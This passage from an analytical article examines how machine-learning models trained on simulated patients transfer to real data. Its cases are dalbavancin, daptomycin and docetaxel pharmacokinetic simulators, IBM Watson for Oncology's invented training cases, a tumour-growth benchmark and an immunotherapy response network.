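In the Carrothers model, both kidney function and weight affect clearance. Baiardi and colleagues found that adding kidney function did not improve their model's fit, so their clearance depends only on weight. They note that all their patients had a creatinine clearance above 30 and that the body also removes dalbavancin by other routes. The Cojutti model that the 2025 study cites for its test uses no patient characteristics, so worse kidney function cannot reduce a virtual patient's clearance in either the Baiardi or the Cojutti model. A second model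 from the Cojutti group, described in *Population Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Analysis of Dalbavancin for Long-Term Treatment* (Cojutti, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2022), does include kidney function, the only characteristic they found to be associated with clearance. Even if the 2025 study used that model instead, its explanation would cover only the Cojutti half of the new patients.

The kidney effect is also probably small. In the randomised trial analysis, drug clearance varied with creatinine clearance to the power 0.21. A fall in creatinine clearance from 119 to 66, the median among Baiardi's patients, would reduce drug clearance by about 12%. Typical drug clearance is 0.053 litres per hour in the Carrothers model and 0.027 in Baiardi's, which is almost 50% lower. Body weight may explain part of that gap, but the choice of equations probably matters more than kidney function.

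An experiment could separate the two causes by changing the patients and the equations one at a time. The table shows week-8 sensitivity for the two combinations the researchers tested.

| | Patients from the training simulator | Patients from the other simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Training equations | 83–85% | Not tested |
| Other equations | Not tested | 6–15% |

If sensitivity fell when the training equations ran on the new patients, the difference in patient characteristics would be enough to cause the failure. The change in equations would also be enough if sensitivity fell when the new equations ran on the original patients. Both could happen, and the size of each effect could depend on which change was made first, as in the kidney example. The Baiardi and Cojutti simulators should be tested separately, because pooling them could hide a failure on one.

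The concentration before the second dose complicates this design because the equations also generate that input, so changing them alters P(X) as well as P(Y|X). To isolate concept shift, researchers would need to compare virtual patients from two simulators with the same age, weight, kidney function, MIC and first concentration. Any remaining difference in their risk of underexposure at week 8 would be concept shift. Sayadi and colleagues have published their code and training simulations, so other researchers could run these tests.

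They would also need to check an odd result. Moving the second dose from day 8 to day 15 should leave more drug in the blood at week 8, and it cut underexposure from 43% to 28% in the training simulator, but underexposure rose from 5.5% to 9.2% in the other simulators. Chance is an unlikely explanation with 980 patients per schedule. The two groups of virtual patients may have differed in some other way, or the simulation may contain an error.

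### How close the simulators are to real patients

A dosing model that performs poorly on another simulator may perform better in a hospital, because that simulator may be wrong. *Population pharmacokinetics of dalbavancin* (Sayadi, Gregoire et al., 2026) later compared predictions from the published equations with 92 concentrations measured in 30 patients at Nantes University Hospital. The predictions used each patient's characteristics and doses but no measured concentrations. They were typically 19% too high for the Carrothers model, 51% too high for the Baiardi model, 55% too low for the Cojutti model without patient characteristics, and 5% too low for the Cojutti model with kidney function.

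This test rules out one of the two possible causes, a simulator with the wrong mix of ages or weights, because each prediction used a real patient's own inputs. A consistent error in one direction therefore points to the equations, or to something about the patients that nobody recorded. By this measure, the training simulator was closer to the Nantes patients than Baiardi's model or the Cojutti model cited for the 2025 test, so the low sensitivity of 6–15% is a poor forecast of what would happen at Nantes. It is better evidence that the model's ability to find underexposed patients depends heavily on which equations are right.

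A measured concentration reduces that dependence. When Sayadi and colleagues updated each set of equations with one reading from the patient, the typical error of the Carrothers model went from 19% too high to 6% too low, and that of the Baiardi model went from 51% too high to 10% too high. A reading reflects everything that affects an individual's drug level, including albumin and other unrecorded factors. The machine-learning model also receives one reading, which may have protected it from some of the simulator's errors, but not all of them, because its prediction of how fast the concentration will fall over the following weeks still depends on simulated patients.

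### Clinical results for dalbavancin

The model performed well on clinical data in the 2025 study. In Limoges, it classified 32 of 34 observations correctly (94%), identifying all three cases of underexposure and giving two false alarms. In Nantes, it correctly classified all seven observations from seven patients, including one case of underexposure.

The model therefore found every underexposed patient, but there were only four. A model that finds 70% of such patients would find all four about a quarter of the time. The high accuracy adds little reassurance, because always answering "adequate" would have been right for 31 of the 34 Limoges observations (91%).

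Sayadi and colleagues enlarged the Limoges data by filling in weeks without a measurement. If a patient's concentration was adequate in week 6, for example, it must also have been adequate in week 5, when it was higher. This added 17 observations of adequate concentrations, all correctly classified. They strengthened the evidence about specificity but could not add any about sensitivity.

The MIC values are a further weakness. The researchers had a measured MIC for only 11 Limoges treatment courses. When they did not know which bacteria were responsible, they assumed 0.25 mg/L, which sets the threshold at about 16.5 mg/L. They drew the virtual patients' MICs at random from a European database. The assumed value affects both an input to the model and the label used to judge it, so some of the "real" outcomes depend partly on an assumption.

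The study also reports that the model did better than Bayesian estimation, the standard method of updating a pharmacokinetic model with a patient's measured concentrations. But the counts for machine learning imply three underexposed cases in Limoges and one in Nantes, while the counts for the Bayesian method imply eight and four. Whether a patient was underexposed cannot depend on which method made the prediction, so the comparison is not usable without a correction or explanation.

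### Nine simulators for daptomycin

Zhang and colleagues pooled nine published models, so they depended less on any single set of equations. Their clinical test was also more demanding than the dalbavancin test, with a full set of concentrations for each patient. It included the 20 infected patients and another 19 receiving renal replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood in place of failing kidneys. The model had to predict AUC from patient characteristics and dose, without any measured concentration.

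| | Simulated patients | Infected patients (20) | Renal replacement patients (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median creatinine clearance (mL/min) | 48 | 69 | 45 |
| Median drug clearance (L/h) | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Median distribution volume (L) | 6.5 | 13.2 | 14.7 |
| Median AUC (mg·h/L) | 684 | 550 | 754 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 14.8% | 23.5% | 22.2% |
| Root mean square error (mg·h/L) | 164 | 141 | 197 |

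For infected patients, the percentage error is higher than in simulation, but the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is lower. RMSE is based on errors in mg·h/L and gives extra weight to large ones, which are more likely when AUCs are large. A 10% error on an AUC of 2,000 is 200, while a 25% error on an AUC of 500 is only 125. Simulated AUCs went up to 3,861, but the highest among the infected patients was 1,455. The lower RMSE thus reflects lower exposures in the real group, and the model was less accurate relative to the AUCs it was predicting. A developer who looked only at RMSE might conclude that the model worked better on real patients than on virtual ones.

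Half of the infected patients had a percentage error of 14% or less, but a few much larger errors raised the mean to 23.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted AUCs into three ranges: below 666, 666 to 939, and above 939 mg·h/L. The model put 15 of the 20 infected patients in the right range. Putting every patient in the lowest range would have been right for 14, but it would have missed both patients in the highest range, whom the model identified. In the renal replacement group, the model was right for 10 of 19 patients. It identified only one of the six with the highest exposures, and high exposure to daptomycin can be toxic.

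### Testing the daptomycin equations directly

The infected patients had better kidney function than the virtual patients as a whole, which would raise their drug clearance and lower their AUC. The model should be able to account for this difference because creatinine clearance is one of its inputs, but it still predicted AUCs that were on average 96 mg·h/L too high.

Zhang and colleagues also applied five of the published pharmacokinetic models directly to the same 20 patients. This is a better test of the equations than the machine-learning test, because each model used the patients' own characteristics and no simulated population was involved. The mean absolute percentage errors were 29%, 35%, 47%, 74% and 106%. All five models overestimated exposure on average, by between 22 and 571 mg·h/L. The real patients evidently cleared the drug faster than the equations predict for people with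 their recorded characteristics. This is evidence of concept shift for this hospital, though 20 patients are too few to measure it precisely or identify its cause.

A model could predict poorly even when it was developed in similar patients. The model with the 106% error was built on data from critically ill patients, and the 20 infected patients were also in intensive care. Its developers may have measured the drug differently, or their patients may have differed in ways that no one recorded.

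Training on nine simulators may have averaged out some of their separate errors. The machine-learning model's 23.5% was better than the result of any of the five published models and less than half their average of 58%. The best published model was much closer, at 29%, with 12 correct classifications to the machine-learning model's 15. The comparison with the average still has some practical meaning, because a doctor would not have known in advance which of the five to choose. Zhang and colleagues caution that the improvement may come from the wider range of patients behind the training data and not from machine learning itself. They did not compare their model with a single pharmacokinetic model fitted to all those patients together.

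The simulation also underestimated distribution volume, a measure of how widely a drug spreads beyond the blood. The median was 6.5 litres in the virtual patients and more than 13 in both real groups. Part of the difference could come from how volume was defined, since pharmacokinetic models divide it among several compartments and the study does not state which volumes it compares. But a larger volume dilutes each dose more, which should lower peak concentrations, and the median peak was lower in the real groups (59 and 57 mg/L) than in the simulation (82 mg/L).

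This error doesn't necessarily affect the model's predictions of AUC, because volume isn't in the formula for AUC at steady state. The same virtual patients would be much less suitable for training a model to predict peak concentrations. A simulator can therefore have harmful concept shift for one label but not another, so developers who reuse it for a new outcome need to test it again.

### Eleven simulators of a cancer drug

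Docetaxel is a chemotherapy drug with a narrow margin between an effective dose and a toxic one, which can cause a dangerous fall in blood cells. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-sectional Comparative Analysis of Eleven Population Pharmacokinetic Models for Docetaxel*, tested published models on 112 drug concentrations from 56 Chinese women with breast cancer. A developer might use the equations they tested to create training data for a machine-learning model, though they did not train one themselves.

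All eleven models typically predicted concentrations that were too low. The median errors ranged from −2.7% to −12.3%, and eight of the eleven were smaller than 10%, which Wang and colleagues count as good accuracy. Individual predictions were much worse. Depending on the model, only 28% to 36% fell within 20% of the measured concentration, and 61% to 70% within 50%. A small median error means only that predictions above and below the truth nearly balance, however far off they are. The model with the smallest median error came within 20% of the measured concentration for 32% of its predictions, while the model that did so most often, at 36%, had a median error of −10.5%.

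Large errors for individual patients can occur without concept shift. Docetaxel's pharmacokinetics can vary up to sevenfold between patients, and even correct equations could not predict all of that variation from age, weight and blood tests. The unpredictable part corresponds to the p(1 − p) part of the error in the kidney example. It is fairer to test a simulator by checking whether its virtual patients vary in the same way as real ones.

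Wang and colleagues ran this test by simulating their dataset 1,000 times with each model and comparing the spread of concentrations with the measured spread. None of the models did well. The best two reproduced the low and middle concentrations, but their 95th percentile was too low. A machine-learning model trained on those virtual patients would have too few examples of people with very high concentrations, who are at greatest risk of blood toxicity. This problem would not have been apparent from the two simulators' median errors, which were −2.9% and −6.8%.

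The reason the simulators failed is less clear. The three models with median errors above 10% were all built on data from non-Chinese patients, and Wang and colleagues suggest that ethnic differences may be responsible. They recommend using a model validated in patients of the same race. Their results support this only weakly, because the model with the smallest median error was built on data from 547 patients in France. That study was the largest of the eleven, and its patients were close to the Chinese group in age and body size. Some of the error may also come from missing data rather than the original equations, because the researchers used a basic version of a published model when the hospital had not recorded a characteristic the full version needed.

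The timing of the blood samples limits the test further. The hospital took two from most patients, one shortly before the end of the infusion and one an hour after it. Concentrations at those times depend heavily on how fast the drug moves from the blood into the tissues, and probably less on clearance, which determines the total exposure (AUC) for a given dose. Typical clearance in the eleven models ranges from 18 to 57 litres per hour, which would mean a threefold difference in AUC on the same dose. Yet the median errors of the models at those extremes differed by only about 7 percentage points. A developer training a model to predict docetaxel AUC would need later samples to find out which of these simulators, if any, has the right clearance.

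## Watson for Oncology and training on invented cancer cases

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was trained partly on patients invented by doctors, with the doctors' treatment choices as labels. Researchers can check a dosing simulator's predictions against measured drug concentrations, but no blood test can confirm that a treatment choice was correct. The right treatment depends on the medical evidence and on which drugs a patient can get.

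IBM began training Watson with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a New York hospital, in 2012, and 230 hospitals were using it by 2018. A doctor entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended".

### How doctors invented the cases

Much of what outsiders know about the training comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). The documents were slides from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division. According to the slides, MSK doctors devised "synthetic" cases, and one or two doctors per type of cancer taught Watson which treatments to recommend. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers "without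 statistical input".

IBM told customers on a February 2017 product page that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases", although it was trained on invented ones. Some researchers who tested the system repeated this claim, including Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*.

The doctors' invented cases amount to a hand-made simulator. The doctors set P_sim(X) when they invent patients and P_sim(Y|X) when they choose treatments. But Watson did not learn everything from these cases. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, describe it as a knowledge-based system with "limited" machine learning. They say experts built its knowledge base mainly from MSK's expertise and the guidelines of the National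 Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. Norden's slides give the guidelines a smaller role and describe the recommendations as reflecting a few specialists' expertise.

Because IBM kept Watson's scoring algorithms confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a bad recommendation came from the invented cases or from the knowledge base. Watson is therefore an imperfect test of training on simulated patients. Covariate shift and concept shift can still affect it, since hand-written rules also depend on assumptions about who the patients are and how doctors should treat them.

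### Unrepresentative patients and personal preferences

A few hundred cases leave out many kinds of patient. For colorectal cancer, Kim and colleagues entered about a dozen facts per patient, including age, stage, earlier chemotherapy and several genetic markers. If each of twelve inputs had only two possible values, they would form 4,096 combinations, over six times the number of lung cancer cases. Many combinations are rare or make no difference to treatment, and a written rule can cover thousands of them. But where Watson relied on the examples, it had to extrapolate to most real patients.

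MSK said the invented cases were representative of groups of its own patients. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher whom STAT interviewed, wanted to see evidence of that. Even if the cases matched MSK's patients, they might not match patients at a hospital in Incheon or Bangkok.

The slides also said that MSK's recommendations, which served as the labels, departed from the NCCN guidelines and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". With one or two doctors per cancer, Watson could learn a doctor's personal preference as a rule. More invented cases from the same doctors would have made Watson better at reproducing it.

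The best-known error in the slides concerns a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding and carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. MSK said it believed this happened during system testing and that no real patient received the advice. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. The error shows that Watson could give dangerous advice, but the cause of the error is unclear. A cancer specialist would be unlikely to choose bevacizumab for such a patient, so a lack of training cases with severe bleeding seems a more likely cause than a mislabeled case. It could also have been a programming error.

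### The case for synthetic patients

MSK defended the use of invented cases. It said that developers had started with historical patient records in 2014, but that IBM found invented cases more suitable because standards of care were changing quickly and old records did not always reflect the current ones. Invented cases could also include a wider range of treatments than MSK's patients had received.

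A model trained on old records learns the treatments of the past, which is concept drift. This is a good reason to replace the labels, but not the patient data. MSK could have taken the characteristics of real patients from its records and asked doctors how they would treat each one today. This would have given Watson a realistic mix of patients with up-to-date treatments.

Invented cases also go out of date unless doctors keep revising them. According to the slides, Watson was slow to incorporate new research and guideline changes. IBM replied that it had released 11 software updates in a year and added national guidelines for several cancers.

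Norden proposed two fixes, the first suited to covariate shift and the second to concept shift. The first was to add enough cases to reflect MSK's practice, with statisticians setting the minimum numbers. This could improve the coverage of inputs, but the labels would still be MSK's. The second was to start from standard treatment guidelines and adapt them to each location, which would change the labels. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either.

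### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Researchers have mostly evaluated Watson by measuring how often it agrees with a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide together how to treat a patient. Wu and colleagues reviewed 26 Watson studies from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. They report agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.8% in their text, but their table also lists 11.9% for gastric cancer.

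The lowest and highest rates are weak evidence about Watson's general performance because the samples were small. The lowest represents 5 of 42 patients, and the highest represents 23 of 24 patients with ovarian cancer. The 23.2% rate comes from a breast cancer study in which Watson was not given the results of a gene test on the tumour. When the researchers added those results, Watson's specificity rose from 21% to 80%, so the missing input probably explains much of the disagreement.

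Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* that studies also define agreement differently. Some count only treatments that Watson labeled "Recommended", while others also accept those labeled "For consideration". In Kim and colleagues' study of 69 patients at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea, the agreement rate was 46.4% under the narrower definition and 87.0% under the broader one.

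Measured agreement with Watson also depends on the standard of comparison. Some studies use the tumour board's advice, and others use the treatment the patient received. Kim and colleagues describe patients with advanced rectal cancer for whom both Watson and the board recommended regorafenib. Some received an older drug because regorafenib was expensive and the national insurance system did not cover it. For these patients, Watson's recommendation matched the board's advice but not the treatment given.

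### Why agreement varies with age and stage

Agreement was often lower for older patients. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice with the treatment given to 656 colon cancer patients, also at Gil Medical Center. Watson's "Recommended" treatments matched the treatment given in 63.8% of patients under 70 and 20.2% of those 70 or older. The overall rate was 48.9%, which implies that about a third of the patients were in the older group. If that share rose to 60% and the rate for each age group stayed the same, overall agreement would fall to about 38%.

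That fall would come entirely from a change in inputs. Even so, training on more elderly patients might not repair it, because the doctors and Watson may follow different rules for the elderly. Kim and colleagues report that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, to patients over 70 because it can damage nerves. If local doctors gave it to some of these patients, extra training cases that followed Watson's rule would only reinforce the disagreement. Among their 69 patients, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference by age, though the group was small.

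Stage, which describes how far a cancer has spread, has a less consistent effect. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies that counted both of Watson's favourable categories as agreement. For colorectal cancer, agreement was 91% in stages I to III and 75% in stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. For lung cancer, it was 63% in the earlier stages and 91% in stage IV, although that difference was not statistically significant.

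The lung cancer results suggest that differences in treatment rules also affect agreement. If the only problem were that Watson had too few advanced cases to learn from, agreement should usually be lower in stage IV. In one of the Chinese studies that Zhou and colleagues included, Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, while Chinese doctors often gave one after the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to Chinese patients tolerating the combination less well. If so, some of the disagreement comes from differences between patients that Watson's inputs did not capture.

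### Drugs that patients cannot get

Concept shift is clearest when a hospital cannot offer the treatment that Watson recommends. Two patients with identical records, one in New York and one in Incheon, should then receive different treatments, even if their doctors agree completely about the medical evidence.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a cognitive computing system for treatment*, found 49% agreement among 185 Korean patients with advanced gastric cancer. They said the rate was low because Korea's national insurance did not cover one drug combination that included trastuzumab, and because Korean doctors routinely used another that US doctors did not. They added that hospitals could customise Watson for their region. Customising it this way in effect makes location an input, which turns some of the concept shift into covariate shift.

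Results from China give a rough idea of how much drug availability can affect agreement between Watson and doctors. In one study that Wu and colleagues reviewed, Watson and the tumour board agreed on only 28 of 102 patients with metastatic breast cancer (27.5%). They disagreed on 30 of the other 74 because China had not yet approved a class of drugs called CDK4/6 inhibitors. Agreement would have been 57% if the drugs had been available and the board had chosen them for all 30. In a study of 149 Chinese lung cancer patients, agreement was 65.8%, and the researchers estimated that it would have been 93.2% if Watson had offered two drugs that Chinese doctors used in place of Western ones.

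These estimates come closer to isolating concept shift than a comparison between two hospitals does, because the patients stay the same and only the available treatments change. But they are optimistic, since a board might reject a newly available drug for other reasons.

Drug availability mattered much less in the largest of the 26 Watson studies, which covered 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients and found 56% agreement. Doctors attributed only 11% of the disagreements to a drug's absence from China. In 48% their clinical judgement differed from Watson's, and in 33% they said Watson's advice did not fit the NCCN guidelines. The remaining 8% involved treatments that Watson did not include.

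### When South Korea began paying for biologic drugs

A change in insurance rules can also reveal concept shift, because doctors' choices can change while Watson's advice stays the same. Wu and colleagues report an example from the study by Lee and colleagues. Before South Korea's insurance system reimbursed biologic drugs for colorectal cancer (antibodies such as bevacizumab and cetuximab), Watson's advice matched the treatment of 64.2% of patients with metastatic disease. After the change, it matched 20.3%. Doctors had started to use the biologic drugs, while Watson's advice still favoured older chemotherapy.

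The study's design supports part of this interpretation. Lee and colleagues ran the records of patients treated between 2009 and 2016 through Watson afterwards. Lee and Lee (2020) report in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams* that no Korean hospital used Watson before September 2016, so it could hardly have influenced these treatment decisions. Wu and colleagues blame earlier versions of Watson for continuing to recommend older drugs after 2013. But if the researchers used a single version for all the patients, any change over time must have come from the patients or their doctors.

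Lee and colleagues also name reimbursement and Watson's failure to recommend bevacizumab and cetuximab among the main reasons for disagreement. Kim and colleagues found that Watson favored older drug combinations over those with bevacizumab and treated a combination that included cetuximab as having little evidence to support it.

The exact size of the fall is less certain. The abstract by Lee and colleagues does not mention it, but gives an almost identical pair of figures, 63.8% and 20.2%, for patients under and over 70. This may be a coincidence, or the review may have mislabelled a result.

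Wu and colleagues also report a P value of 0.003, which seems too high for this difference. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance. Judging from tables in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, 145 of the 656 patients had stage IV cancer, and Oehring and colleagues give their overall agreement as 35.9%. If agreement was 64.2% before the change and 20.3% after it, about 50 of these patients must have come before the change and 95 after. With groups of that size, the P value would be below one in a million. The comparison may have covered only some of the stage IV patients, or used a different definition of agreement.

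Even if the figures are right, they do not completely isolate concept shift, because the patients before and after the change were different people. They may have differed in age, for example. But if the age-specific rates from the whole study also applied to metastatic disease, age alone is very unlikely to explain the fall, because nearly all the patients would have to have been under 70 before the change and 70 or older afterwards. Differences in general health, earlier treatment or genetic testing could also have contributed, as could new research that changed doctors' minds about the drugs.

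In a stronger test, one tumour board would choose treatments for the same patient records twice, once with biologic drugs reimbursed and once without. The inputs would be identical, so any difference in Watson's agreement with the board would come from the change in treatment choices. Researchers could also check whether agreement stayed constant over the same years for patients whose treatment did not involve biologic drugs. If it fell for them too, reimbursement could not be the whole explanation.

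### Agreement and correct treatment

A tumour board's choice is not always the only good treatment. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the board's choices followed the NCCN guidelines for 97.1% of patients and Watson's did for about 90%, but Watson's "Recommended" treatments matched the board's choice for only 46.4%. The guidelines often allow several drug combinations, and the board and Watson ranked them differently. Many of these disagreements may have made little difference to patients.

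Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) tested quality more directly in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. Oncologists judged Watson's options and the treatments that 313 patients had received at a Bangkok hospital, without knowing which was which. In 30% of cases they rated at least one of the two unacceptable. In another 32 cases they found both acceptable but preferred one, choosing Watson's 18 times and the hospital's 14 times. In these cases, the hospital's choice was evidently not a reliable guide to the better treatment. Several of the researchers worked for IBM, and the study measured expert opinion rather than patient outcomes.

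IBM promoted high agreement rates, such as 96% for lung cancer at a hospital in Bangalore, but Norden's slides described such agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

Two studies of colorectal cancer found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. One of them, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020), included 175 patients in China. But agreement in that study was 87.5% for stage I and 47.1% for stage IV, so the group whose treatment matched included more people with early cancer, who tend to live longer whatever Watson recommends.

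After statistical adjustment, the researchers still found a death rate about 2.8 times as high when the treatment did not match. But adjustment can only account for what the records contain. Doctors may depart from standard treatment because a patient is frail or cannot afford a drug, and both can shorten survival. To find out whether Watson's advice helped, researchers would need to compare similar patients whose doctors did and did not have access to it, ideally by assigning access at random. Norden warned in June 2017 that a rigorous study could embarrass IBM and damage its business, because the company was already selling the system around the world.

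## Cancer models trained on simulated tumours and trials

Doctors invented the cases for Watson, but other simulated cancer data come from equations that calculate how a treatment affects a tumour. Some models trained on such data have been tested only on other simulated tumours. The strongest evidence of transfer to real patients comes from medical imaging, where a program adds artificial tumours to real scans.

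### A benchmark based on tumour growth

A patient's record shows what happened under the treatment he or she received, but not what would have happened under another. A simulator can show both, so researchers often use one to test models that predict treatment effects. A common choice is a lung cancer simulator that Changran Geng and colleagues published in 2017. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *COSTAR*, give its equation for the tumour's volume, V, from one day to the next:

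V(t+1) = V(t) × [1 + ρ log(K / V(t)) − β_c C(t) − (α_r d(t) + β_r d(t)²) + e_t]

The term with ρ makes the tumour grow, but growth slows as its volume approaches the limit K. Chemotherapy at concentration C(t) and radiotherapy at dose d(t) shrink the tumour, and e_t is a little random noise. Each virtual patient has their own growth rate and sensitivity to treatment.

Another equation decides who gets treatment. The probability of chemotherapy on a given day is

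p(t) = σ(γ × (D(t) − 6.5) / 13)

Here D(t) is the tumour's average diameter in centimetres over the past 15 days, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Radiotherapy follows the same rule. The parameter γ controls how strongly treatment depends on tumour size. When γ is 10, a patient with a 3 cm tumour has a 6% chance of chemotherapy each day and one with a 10 cm tumour has a 94% chance. When γ is 0, every patient has a 50% chance.

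Meng and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 virtual patients with γ set to 10 (the source data) and tested it on 1,000 with γ set to 0 (the target data). Patient histories with treated small tumours or untreated large ones are therefore rare in the source data and common in the target data. But γ does not appear in the growth equation, so a tumour of a given size responds to a given treatment the same way in both datasets.

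The patients' hidden sensitivities could still have caused concept shift, like the unrecorded genetic variant in the kidney example. They don't, because the treatment rule uses only tumour sizes, which are part of the recorded history. If θ stands for a patient's hidden parameters, then

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × P(tumour sizes | treatments, θ) × P(treatments | tumour sizes)

Only the last factor depends on γ, and it does not contain θ, so it cancels out. Source and target patients with the same history therefore have the same distribution of hidden parameters, and the same distribution of future outcomes under the same treatment, so the benchmark tests only covariate shift.

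To test concept shift, researchers would have to change the growth equation between training and testing. Suppose a tumour grows by 1% a day and the simulator's chemotherapy removes 3% a day, so that 55% of the tumour is left after 30 days. If the real drug were half as effective, 86% would be left. A patient who had not yet had chemotherapy would have the same history in either case, so a model could rank first in the benchmark and still overestimate the drug's effect for every such patient.

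### Results on the benchmark

COSTAR is a transformer, a type of neural network, that first learns to summarise patient histories without using future outcomes. It learns to give similar summaries to slightly altered copies of one history and different summaries to different histories. It then learns to predict those outcomes. The table shows the root mean square error, averaged over predictions one to six days ahead.

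| Method | Target data (γ = 0) | Target data, after further training on 100 target patients | Source data (γ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSTAR | 0.90 | 0.88 | 3.62 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 4.13 |
| Causal Transformer, without balancing | 1.14 | 0.97 | 6.45 |
| Causal Transformer, with balancing | 1.28 | 1.06 | 7.54 |
| Counterfactual recurrent network, without balancing | 1.20 | 1.17 | 6.20 |
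| Counterfactual recurrent network, with balancing | 2.10 | 1.87 | 6.38 |

COSTAR had the lowest average error on the target data, but its error was only 6% lower than that of the marginal structural model, a much simpler linear method. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the simpler method predicted two and three days ahead more accurately.

Balancing trains a network to produce similar summaries of patients regardless of which treatment they are about to receive. It made both networks worse here, which fits the earlier finding that making inputs match can discard information about outcomes.

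Every method had a lower error on the target data than on the source data, although it had trained on the source data. This doesn't show that the shift helped, because when γ is 10, tumours often go untreated until they are large, and large tumours probably produce large errors in volume. To measure the harm from the shift, researchers would need to compare these models with others trained on many more target patients than the 100 in the target training set.

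Meng and colleagues also trained models on real hospital records from patients aged 20 to 45 and tested them on 1,737 records from patients aged 85 or over. COSTAR's error was 0.52, compared with 0.67 for the next best method. But the researchers simulated the outcomes in these records too, so the experiment can't show whether very old patients respond differently to treatment, the main worry about applying a model trained on young adults to them.

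### Virtual patients for an immunotherapy drug

PD-1 is a protein on immune cells that tumours can use to switch those cells off. Drugs such as nivolumab block it, but many patients do not respond to them. In *Systems biology informed neural networks (SBINN) predict response and novel combinations*, Przedborski, Smalley and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on virtual patients to predict which patients will respond.

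Their simulator has 17 differential equations for cancer cells, immune cells, the drug and the signalling proteins that pass between the cells. The researchers fitted it to ex vivo experiments, which used living tissue taken from 50 patients with head and neck cancer. Each culture contained pieces of a patient's tumour with that patient's immune cells and blood plasma. It received nivolumab at 0, 24 and 48 hours, and measurements ended at 72 hours.

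The researchers created virtual patients by varying the starting levels and reaction rates with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each quantity into slices, draws one value from each slice and combines the values of different quantities at random. This covers the ranges more evenly than ordinary random sampling. A simulated trial typically had at least 200,000 virtual patients, each of whom went through the 72-hour protocol. A virtual patient counted as a responder if the tumour was no larger at the end than at the start.

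Uniform sampling is useful for exploring the range of results the equations can produce, but it does not reproduce a real population. In the untreated cultures, the signalling protein IL-6 ranged from 149 to 35,884 pg/mL. Sampling uniformly over that range would give 90% of virtual patients a level above about 3,700 pg/mL, however rare such levels are in reality. Przedborski and colleagues acknowledge that the real values follow normal or log-normal distributions, and that they left out age and sex. Reweighting the virtual patients might reduce this covariate shift.

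### What the researchers checked against human tissue

Przedborski and colleagues tested the network on 37 of the 50 patients, the ones with complete measurements. About eight of these were responders. One measure of performance was the probability that the network ranks a random responder above a random non-responder, where guessing scores 0.5. (Its usual name is also AUC, but it has nothing to do with drug exposure.)

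| Training data | Test data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual patients | Virtual patients | 0.90 |
| Virtual patients | 37 real cultures | 0.70 |
| Virtual patients, then 28 real cultures | 9 real cultures, repeated ten times | 0.84 |
| 28 real cultures | 9 real cultures, repeated ten times | 0.61 |

The score fell from 0.90 to 0.70 when the network was tested on real tissue, but the group was so small that 0.70 is only a rough estimate. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 0.92, so the network's true performance on real tissue could be no better than guessing or as good as before.

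Training on virtual patients first seems to have helped, though probably by less than the difference between 0.84 and 0.61. With six directly measured inputs, a network trained only on real cultures scored 0.75, and one trained first on virtual patients scored 0.82. That difference was not statistically significant.

The network that scored 0.84 also relied on the rate at which immune cells kill cancer cells, which nobody had measured. A separate network estimated this rate from levels of the protein interferon gamma, with an error of only 0.06% on simulated data. To help that network learn, the researchers had strengthened the correlation between the killing rate and the protein's starting level in the virtual patients. If the correlation is weaker in real tumours, the same protein levels correspond to different killing rates there, and the researchers' adjustment introduced concept shift.

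The labels also differed. In the simulator, response meant that the tumour had not grown. The researchers had no clinical outcomes for the real patients, so they divided the cultures into responders and non-responders by their levels of granzyme and perforin, two proteins that immune cells release to kill other cells. Even if the simulator predicted tumour size perfectly, its labels could differ from those given to the cultures. Further training on real cultures can correct the mismatch, but only by making the network better at predicting protein levels.

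### From a three-day culture to a patient

Several steps separate those protein levels from a benefit to the patient, and the study tested none of them. The proteins would have to indicate that cancer cells are dying in the culture. Cell death over three days would have to predict that the patient's tumour shrinks over the following months, even though a culture cannot receive new immune cells from the rest of the body. The shrinkage would have to lead to a longer or better life. Researchers could test much of this by following patients who gave tissue and later took the drug.

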